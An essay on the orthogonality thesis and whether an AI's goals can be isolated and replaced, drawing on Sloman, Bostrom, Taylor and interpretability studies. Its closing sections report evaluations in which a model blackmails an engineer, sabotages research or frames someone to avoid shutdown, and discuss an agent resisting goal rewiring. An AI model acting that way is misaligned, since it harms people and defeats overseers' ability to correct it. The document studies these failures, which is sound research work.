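Both assumptions have substantial support among philosophers. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of the specialists in this area accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. From these figures alone, between 7% and 41% of them could hold both views. Dung adds that moral realists are probably more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure may be well below 41%.

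Dung replies that internalism allows for a machine that explains why killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and write admirable papers but feel no inclination to do what they recommend. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that she sincerely judges anything to be right. They say she is using moral words without fully meaning them. In the same way, internalism implies only that the machine never made a genuine moral judgement, which would not make it any less dangerous.

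This reply works well against the argument as stated. Even if the machine's judgement were genuine, internalism guarantees only a minimal motivation to act on it, and a stronger wish for paperclips could outweigh that motivation.

A critic could argue that a machine can't be very intelligent without real moral understanding. *the domain of orthogonality*, a post on an online forum, suggests that predicting and planning well for some goals may require a full grasp of moral facts. A skilled swindler, for example, has to know what honest people will object to. If fully grasping moral facts necessarily motivates a machine to act on them, it could not pursue those goals brilliantly and remain indifferent to morality. But predicting a moral judgement doesn't require sharing it, just as a historian with no religion can predict quite accurately which foods a medieval monk would refuse.

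Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the usual argument for existential risk from AI uses two different notions of intelligence. People who are intelligent in the ordinary, general sense can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, so a superintelligent machine should be able to ask this too. Dung agrees that it probably could, but sees no reason why it would then change its goal. If a machine wants only paperclips, changing its goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips.

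Dung's answer relies on the idea that something can motivate the machine only if it serves a goal the machine already has. Sloman's theory gives a reason to doubt this as a general rule, because his motive generators can produce a wish that serves no earlier goal, such as the wish to comfort a crying child. A designer could likewise build a generator triggered by moral conclusions, so that whenever a machine concluded that it ought to help someone, it would begin to want to, even if helping served none of its earlier goals.

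The example doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because a designer could leave this generator out. To refute the thesis this way, a critic would have to show that no machine could be highly intelligent without such a generator, and that doesn't follow from moral realism and internalism.

### Could a goldfish long for its mother?

Sloman used to ask his philosophy students whether a goldfish could long for its mother. The abstract of *Towards a grammar of emotions* lists what this would require. The fish would have to represent its mother in some way, believe that she was not nearby, represent the possibility of being close to her, and want it to come about. The desire would also have to intrude on whatever else the fish was doing, such as catching smaller fish. If the fish could calmly put the desire aside, it would have only a preference.

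A goldfish probably fails several of these tests. Sloman made similar points about newborn babies, who probably can't have a strong ambition to be elected president. He compared such cases to an operating system that always runs each program to the end before starting another. It makes no sense to ask how many levels of priority such a system gives to interrupts.

Most of the requirements for longing concern the ability to represent a goal and act on it. Bostrom's qualification "more or less" covers these, because he allowed that a simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal or the intelligence to connect it with its decisions. The goldfish belongs in the corner of his graph with low intelligence and complicated goals. The sand counter is in the opposite corner, with high intelligence and a simple goal, and the goldfish example gives no reason to think that a sand counter is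 impossible.

The last requirement differs from the others because more intelligence would not supply it. A brilliant machine that finished every task before looking at the next could have the goal of being near its maker and pursue it with great skill. But it couldn't long for its maker, because no desire could interrupt its other work. Its architecture would limit the ways it could want something, however intelligent it became. This limit doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only which goals an agent can have.

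An argument from architecture would count against the thesis if the parts that make an agent intelligent also required it to have particular final goals. Sloman and Croucher's 1981 argument is somewhat similar, because it reasons from what an intelligent robot needs to the states it will be capable of, but those states are emotional disturbances rather than final goals. An agent whose final goal was to count grains of sand could become frantic whenever the tide came in and still have that goal.

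Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence can't do without values. Living things have to maintain themselves, and evolution has given them many built-in preferences for what helps them and against what harms them. An intelligence without such values would have far too many possibilities to search, and no real computer could calculate a realistic measure of how good each outcome was. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge and so learn what is relevant.

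Sloman had also preferred rules of thumb to maximising a single quantity. So Heylighen has a good point against a machine that tries to evaluate everything. But a sand-counting machine could also use rules of thumb, such as tracking tides and ignoring politics unless it affects the beach. It could use its own goal to judge what is relevant. Heylighen's argument is better evidence about what machines trained on human writing are likely to value than about which machines are possible.

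### Where the two approaches differ

Sloman and his colleagues wanted to explain how a mind works, while Bostrom and Armstrong wanted to know what one could infer about a machine's goals from its intelligence. Their views can therefore differ without conflicting.

| | Sloman's designs | The orthogonality thesis and its defenders |
|---|---|---|
| What a goal is | A specification inside the agent, which other parts read and act on | An ultimate aim; for Armstrong, an outcome that the agent reaches from very different starting points |
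| One goal or many | Many, some with no common measure | Usually one in the examples, though an agent may have several |
| Where goals come from | Evolution, designers, learning and motive generators | Any source |
| Whether goals stay fixed | They can change, and so can the rules for changing them | An agent usually has a reason to protect its final goals |
| Which combinations are possible | Those that the architecture supports | More or less all |
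| Very high intelligence | Not a separate topic | The main concern |

The two definitions of a goal can give different answers about the same machine. Armstrong pointed out that a person with a gun to his head will work hard at almost any task, and that the gunman and his victim could both be built into a single machine. One part would check progress on a task such as assembling cars, and would punish the other part if it slacked. The whole machine would produce cars from many starting points, so by Armstrong's test it has the goal of making cars. Sloman would look inside and find a part whose only goal is to avoid punishment, and which makes cars as a means to that end. If the checking part broke down, the other part would have no reason to keep making cars. Armstrong expected a humanlike worker to adopt the task as its own goal before long, in which case both definitions would give the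 same answer.

Having many goals also creates problems that the thesis largely does not address. Armstrong thought a designer could combine two agents into one by letting them negotiate a joint aim, probably with no loss of intelligence, since committees of two can work very well. But the simulated nursemaid did worse as the number of babies grew, and the delivery robot could not assess a bicycle's relevance to all forty of its goals in time. Armstrong excluded goals that take twenty years to check, but a two-second delay can be too long for an agent that must act quickly.

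The two arguments differ most over whether goals stay fixed. Bostrom argued that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later. A machine that expects to make a million paperclips, but none if someone rewires it to make staples, has a good reason to resist the rewiring. But he allowed that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal, so that others who could inspect its goals would trust it. It might also discard part of a complicated goal if that part took up a lot of storage and was unlikely ever to matter.

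This argument is less decisive for an agent with several independent motives. Suppose someone offers the surveyor a pill that will make him stop caring about his friend. His wish to write to the friend counts against taking it. His wish to finish the job counts in favour, because he would have fewer distractions. Each motive gives him a reason to keep it and perhaps a reason to remove competing motives. If he has no common measure for friendship and work, the argument doesn't determine what he will do.

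Bostrom's argument also assumes that the agent can foresee a change in its goals and compare the new goals with its current ones. The student nurse who came to care about empty drips never made such a comparison, because her new motives developed during her training while she was attending to her patients. Bostrom recognised that people often let their goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. People sometimes even choose the change, as when someone who isn't fond of children decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake later.

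Sloman's robot, whose goals grow out of its history, is therefore one of the many agents that the orthogonality thesis allows. But intelligent machines need not all develop this way. Bostrom concluded that nobody should simply assume that a superintelligent machine will have the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence or scientific curiosity. In his epilogue, Sloman imagined young robots eager to learn. A designer might be able to build such robots, but intelligence alone would not make them eager.

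### Anticipation, ancestry and influence

An earlier writer may have had the same idea as a later one, drawn on the same source, or influenced the later one, and only influence requires a connection between the two.

McCarthy came closest to anticipating the orthogonality thesis, because his remark covered machines of arbitrarily high ability. Sloman anticipated part of it in 1978, when he used the motivational store to treat what an agent wants as something a designer could specify. He didn't claim that every goal could go with every level of intelligence, and his interest in what each architecture can support led him to look for limits.

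Toda anticipated a different idea that Bostrom's paper also defends, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same means, such as staying in existence. Toda's Fungus-Eater, described fifty years earlier, is a clear example because it eats only so that it can mine more uranium.

Both approaches go back to Hume. Sloman's 2009 note discusses Hume's remark about reason and the passions, Bostrom drew support from Hume's theory of motivation, and Armstrong called the orthogonality thesis analogous to Hume's view but narrower. Writers who start from Hume may well reach similar conclusions without reading one another.

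There is no comparable evidence that the early designers influenced the thesis. Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers don't cite Simon, Sloman, McCarthy or Toda. For earlier work on the motives of artificial agents, both cite the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, and Bostrom also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. The older ideas could still have reached Bostrom and Armstrong indirectly, through reading or conversations they didn't cite.

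The documented influence is on theories of emotion. Sloman wrote in 2001 that Simon's ideas had strongly influenced his paper with Croucher, and in 1987 Oatley and Johnson-Laird cited both that paper and Simon's.

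## Whether goals can be taken out and replaced

Sloman's ball-fetching robot keeps its desires in a separate store, so a programmer could replace the sentence about the ball with one about a shoe without changing the planner. In 1978, Sloman had already given reasons to doubt that every intelligent machine has a separate store for its goals.

### Why a mind is not like an engine

Sloman wrote in his 1978 book that ordinary ideas of part and whole do not apply to programs, since two programs can each contain the other. He listed the motivational store separately from the store of beliefs because they do different jobs, but he added that they need not exist separately.

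People keep information in diaries, on signposts and in the marks they cut on trees to find their way back, and Sloman counted even these things as part of the mind. Suppose the surveyor writes "answer Friday's letter" in his notebook and doesn't think about it again until he turns the page. Until then, one of his motives is stored in the notebook, and an investigator who could read every purpose stored in his brain would miss it.

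Motives can also be hard to find in an agent. Sloman noted that an agent may store a motive as a plain statement of fact or leave it implicit in its procedures for making decisions. If those procedures never consider jumping off a roof, there is no stored rule against jumping to delete. Sloman thought that such an agent would find it harder to revise how it makes decisions.

Sloman's later paper *The Mind as a Control System* (1993) discusses states that resemble beliefs and states that resemble desires. In a simple thermostat, the two are completely separate. A metal strip bends as the room's temperature changes, so its curve resembles a belief about the temperature. The knob's setting resembles a desire, because the heating goes on or off to bring the room to that temperature. Anyone can turn the knob from 18 degrees to 22 without touching the strip. But Sloman thought that a mind has many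 control loops, which share the same senses and limbs and hold different kinds of information. Some of its states may not fit neatly into either category. For instance, a half-finished plan contains facts about a route and also commits the agent to taking it.

### Three claims about separate goals

Someone who talks about a machine's goals as if they were a part of it may be making any of three claims:

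- A designer can build an intelligent system that keeps its goals in a separate store.
- Every intelligent system has such a store.
- Someone can swap one of a system's goals for another without changing anything else about it.

Two imaginary delivery robots work in a very small town, where the bakery is west of the square, the library is east and the station is south. One robot, a route planner, stores a street map and a destination and uses them to work out the way. The other stores neither. Its makers trained it by rewarding it whenever it reached the bakery, and it learned which movement to make for each view from its camera. Researchers call such a learned connection between situations and actions a policy. The table shows the policy it learned and the one it would have learned if the reward had been at the library.

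| Where the robot is | Trained to reach the bakery | Trained to reach the library |
|---|---|---|
| Station | go north | go north |
| Square | go west | go east |
| Bakery | stop | go east |
| Library | go west | stop |

Both robots take the shortest way to the bakery from anywhere in town. A programmer can send the planner to the library by replacing one word. The trained robot has no such word, and the nearest thing it has to a stored goal is its instruction to stop at the bakery. Suppose the programmer moves that instruction to the library and has the robot go east from the bakery instead. Starting from the station, the robot will go north to the square and west to the bakery, then back and forth between the two until its battery runs out. The programmer also has to change the instruction for the square, and in a town with a thousand junctions, might have to change hundreds of others.

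The planner shows that a designer can build a separate goal store, but the trained robot pursues its goal skilfully without one. A critic could fairly object that the trained robot's four rules are not intelligence, since it would be lost as soon as a street was closed. Perhaps only a system with something like a map and a destination can cope with enough unforeseen situations to count as intelligent, but these two simple examples can't settle that question.

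Replacing a robot's goal can fail even when the goal is stored separately from the robot's knowledge, because the old goal can shape what the robot learns. Suppose a robot learned its map while making deliveries to a bakery, so the map shows every alley near the bakery and nothing beyond the library. A programmer can easily enter an address in the far suburbs, but the robot will not get there because the suburbs aren't on its map.

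An agent may also regenerate a goal that has been removed. Beaudoin (2026), in *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, argues that goals are products of an agent's architecture. In one example, a household robot is vacuuming when it detects that its owner has collapsed, and it generates a new top-level motive to summon medical help. Deleting that motive from a store would achieve little, because the robot's motive generator would detect the owner on the floor and produce it again, so the programmer would have to change the generator. If the robot were attached to its owner in anything like the way humans form attachments, the programmer would have to change many generators, along with their associated habits and expectations.

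Beaudoin thinks that many current AI systems can derive subgoals from a task a user gives them, but he distinguishes this from generating their own top-level motives. If a system only derives subgoals, changing its task is about as easy as changing a route planner's destination. That makes it easy to overlook whatever else in the system affects its behavior.

### What the orthogonality thesis needs

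The orthogonality thesis requires only that for more or less every level of intelligence and every final goal, some agent could have both. A design with a separate goal store supports the thesis, because changing the stored goal gives a different agent. But the thesis could be true without such a design. Trainers who wanted a library robot could train a new one from scratch, rewarding it for reaching the library. They would then have two equally skilful robots with different goals, but they couldn't take the goal out of either.

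Arbital also gives a stronger version of the thesis, which holds that making an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of computing how to achieve the goal. This version is about making the agent, so it doesn't imply that anyone could change the goal afterwards either.

Replacing a goal matters much more to people who have already built a machine and find that it has the wrong one. The thesis implies that an equally intelligent machine with a better goal is possible, but not that they can turn their machine into it.

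### When better knowledge changes the goal

Swapping a goal means keeping an agent's intelligence and changing what it wants. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) considered the reverse case, in which an agent becomes more intelligent and might be expected to keep its goal. Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, though not so much that all intelligent agents end up with the same ones. The title extends Bostrom's geometrical metaphor, in which values and intelligence are at right angles if they are unrelated. They would be parallel if intelligence fully determined values, and Taylor thinks the angle is somewhere in between.

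Taylor argues that agents express their goals in terms of what they take to exist, and that more intelligent agents revise their view of what exists. Suppose the planner's destination is "the bakery," which its old map marks as a single building. A better map shows a bakehouse at the back and a shop at the front, with doors on different streets. Nothing in the old goal determines which door the robot should go to. The robot needs a rule for translating the old map into the new one, and more than one rule will fit all its past deliveries. Taylor looked at existing proposals for translating goals this way and found none satisfactory. She thinks a goal such as making paperclips is most natural for an agent of about human intelligence, and would fit less well into the thinking of an agent with a much deeper understanding of physics.

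Taylor takes Arbital's stronger version to imply something about the length of an agent's program:

length of the agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant

But a goal can reuse concepts that the agent needs anyway. Suppose the intelligence takes 1,000 lines of code, and a certain goal takes 200 lines, 150 of which are already among the 1,000. The whole agent takes 1,050 lines. With another 200-line goal that shares nothing with the rest, it takes 1,200. If shorter programs are more likely to arise, as is usually assumed, an agent of this design is more likely to have the first goal. The second goal is still possible, so this argument counts against the stronger version but not against Bostrom's thesis.

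Taylor also doubts that one can always tell values from beliefs. In a made-up example, two robots have to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

| | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 20% | 50% |
| Benefit of an umbrella if it rains | 40 | 16 |
| Nuisance of an umbrella if it stays dry | 5 | 8 |
| Expected benefit | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | 0.5 × 16 = 8 |
| Expected nuisance | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 |

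Both robots compare 8 with 4 and take the umbrella. Their beliefs and values differ, but the differences cancel out, so an observer who saw only the decision could not detect them.

This may matter because evidence does not always bring beliefs together in the end. Some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms. Taylor refers to logical induction, a mathematical model of a reasoner that has limited computing time and keeps revising its probabilities for such statements. Two such reasoners may settle on different probabilities even if they think forever. If these probabilities affect what an agent does, they work rather like values, and they change as the agent thinks more. Taylor concludes that something much like a final goal changes with intelligence, but that agents do not all arrive at the same one.

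The umbrella example shows a limit on what an observer can infer from behaviour, but a designer can still keep beliefs and values separate. Anyone who opened up the first robot would find the 20% and the 40 in different places. The argument against separating them is stronger for human beings, whose brains, Taylor points out, do not seem to divide into a part for beliefs and a part for values. People who reflect on morality often come to want different things, and the language they use to report their values changes with their beliefs.

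In a comment on *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Wei Dai argued that the practical problem is unchanged. If superintelligent machines can end up with different values, and only some of those are values that people have or ought to have, it matters as much as ever which ones a machine gets. He also thought that the lack of a satisfactory way to translate goals was very weak evidence that none exists. Taylor answered that the matter is less important than Dai supposed, because people would have less influence over the result and could influence only a translation of their values.

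Wei Dai's point about the practical problem holds at any angle above zero. Taylor could still be right that people would have to aim at something other than their present values. She guessed that the angle is about three degrees, which would mean that values almost follow from intelligence, but admitted that "it's unclear what question I am even guessing the answer to." One reader suggested sixty degrees. Taylor also thinks that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible, so she disagrees with Bostrom more about which agents are likely to exist than about which could exist.

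### A goal inside a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for goals inside a trained policy much larger than the delivery robot's table. Other researchers had trained this neural network, which has 3.5 million adjustable numbers, to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. When Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the top-right corner, and in a few mazes to neither.

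Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner, and tried to predict which path the network would take. They used the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and to the fork, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, whereas always predicting the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer to the fork in a straight line, even after they allowed for the number of steps. The network therefore seemed to have two goals, and features of the maze helped to determine which one it pursued.

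About halfway through its processing, the network has 128 grids of numbers, each 16 by 16. Eleven of these grids had high values at the place corresponding to the cheese. To test whether the network used these grids, the researchers copied their values from one maze into another. Across 200 mazes, values from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases. Values from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%, so the grids must also carry a little information about something else.

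The researchers then raised one number out of 32,768, in one of the eleven grids. The network often went to the corresponding place in the maze instead of to the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the edit averaged 0.647 on a measure of how likely the network was to go straight to the chosen place. Editing all eleven grids raised the average to 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

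Training had produced something a little like a goal store, although nobody designed one. But after the edit the network behaved as if there were cheese at the new place, so one could equally say that the researchers had given it a false belief and left its goal alone. The eleven grids both record where the cheese is and steer the network's movements, much as a half-finished plan does. To replace the goal completely, someone would have to make the network look for something other than cheese, with the same skill.

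### Changing how a language model behaves

Language models can do far more than solve mazes, and developers mostly change their dispositions through further training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, in fictional situations that offered an unethical way to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. The model could blackmail an engineer in one test, sabotage research in another, and frame someone for a crime in the third.

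The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour by Claude Sonnet 4 on the three tests. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Further training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI discusses its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
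| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set of examples had a surprisingly small effect, given that every one showed an AI doing the right thing in a situation much like the tests. In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma instead, and the AI only had to say something sensible about it. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate was 19%, so the quality of the reasoning evidently mattered a great deal.

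Training on situations like the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. If Claude had one goal store and training wrote a better goal into it, either kind of training should have improved its behaviour everywhere. Training on situations like the tests seems instead to have worked rather like correcting a few rows of the delivery robot's table. But the effect of training on advice carried over to situations very different from those in the training, which a table of separate responses would not explain. Claude must have some more general dispositions, even if nobody can locate them.

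Another result makes it less clear that the model has a single set of goals. Unlike a planner, which keeps its destination whatever it is called, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in variants of the research sabotage test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that under another name the model relied less on its safety training and more on what it had learned from existing writing about AI, including science fiction.

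The researchers tried to change those expectations directly by training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the improvement from such documents lasted through later training by reward. Even so, the models gave somewhat different answers when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought.

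What a model learns from training also depends on what it has already learned. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to insert a goal without changing the rest of the model.

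*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more support to the idea that goals can be replaced. In this study, AI agents devised training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around the rules. The most successful methods reduced these failures significantly while largely preserving the model's general ability, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that trainers can change some of a model's dispositions without making it much less capable. However, a tendency to flatter is not a final goal, and removing it is easier to imagine than giving a model a wholly different purpose.

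Designers can also plan for separation from the start. In 2026, Anthropic described a method for confining knowledge with dangerous uses to particular modules of a language model, which an operator can switch on or off. These modules are fairly similar to engine parts, but a goal may be harder to confine than knowledge because it has to influence what the model does with everything it knows.

The success of the advice examples may not be typical. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside the company's models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often carries over badly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing out its reasoning,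 so developers may learn less about a model's motives from what it writes. His team therefore wants to examine the models' internal activity directly. Mini and colleagues could find their eleven grids by looking at pictures of all 128, but finding whatever makes Claude behave worse under another name will take much better methods.
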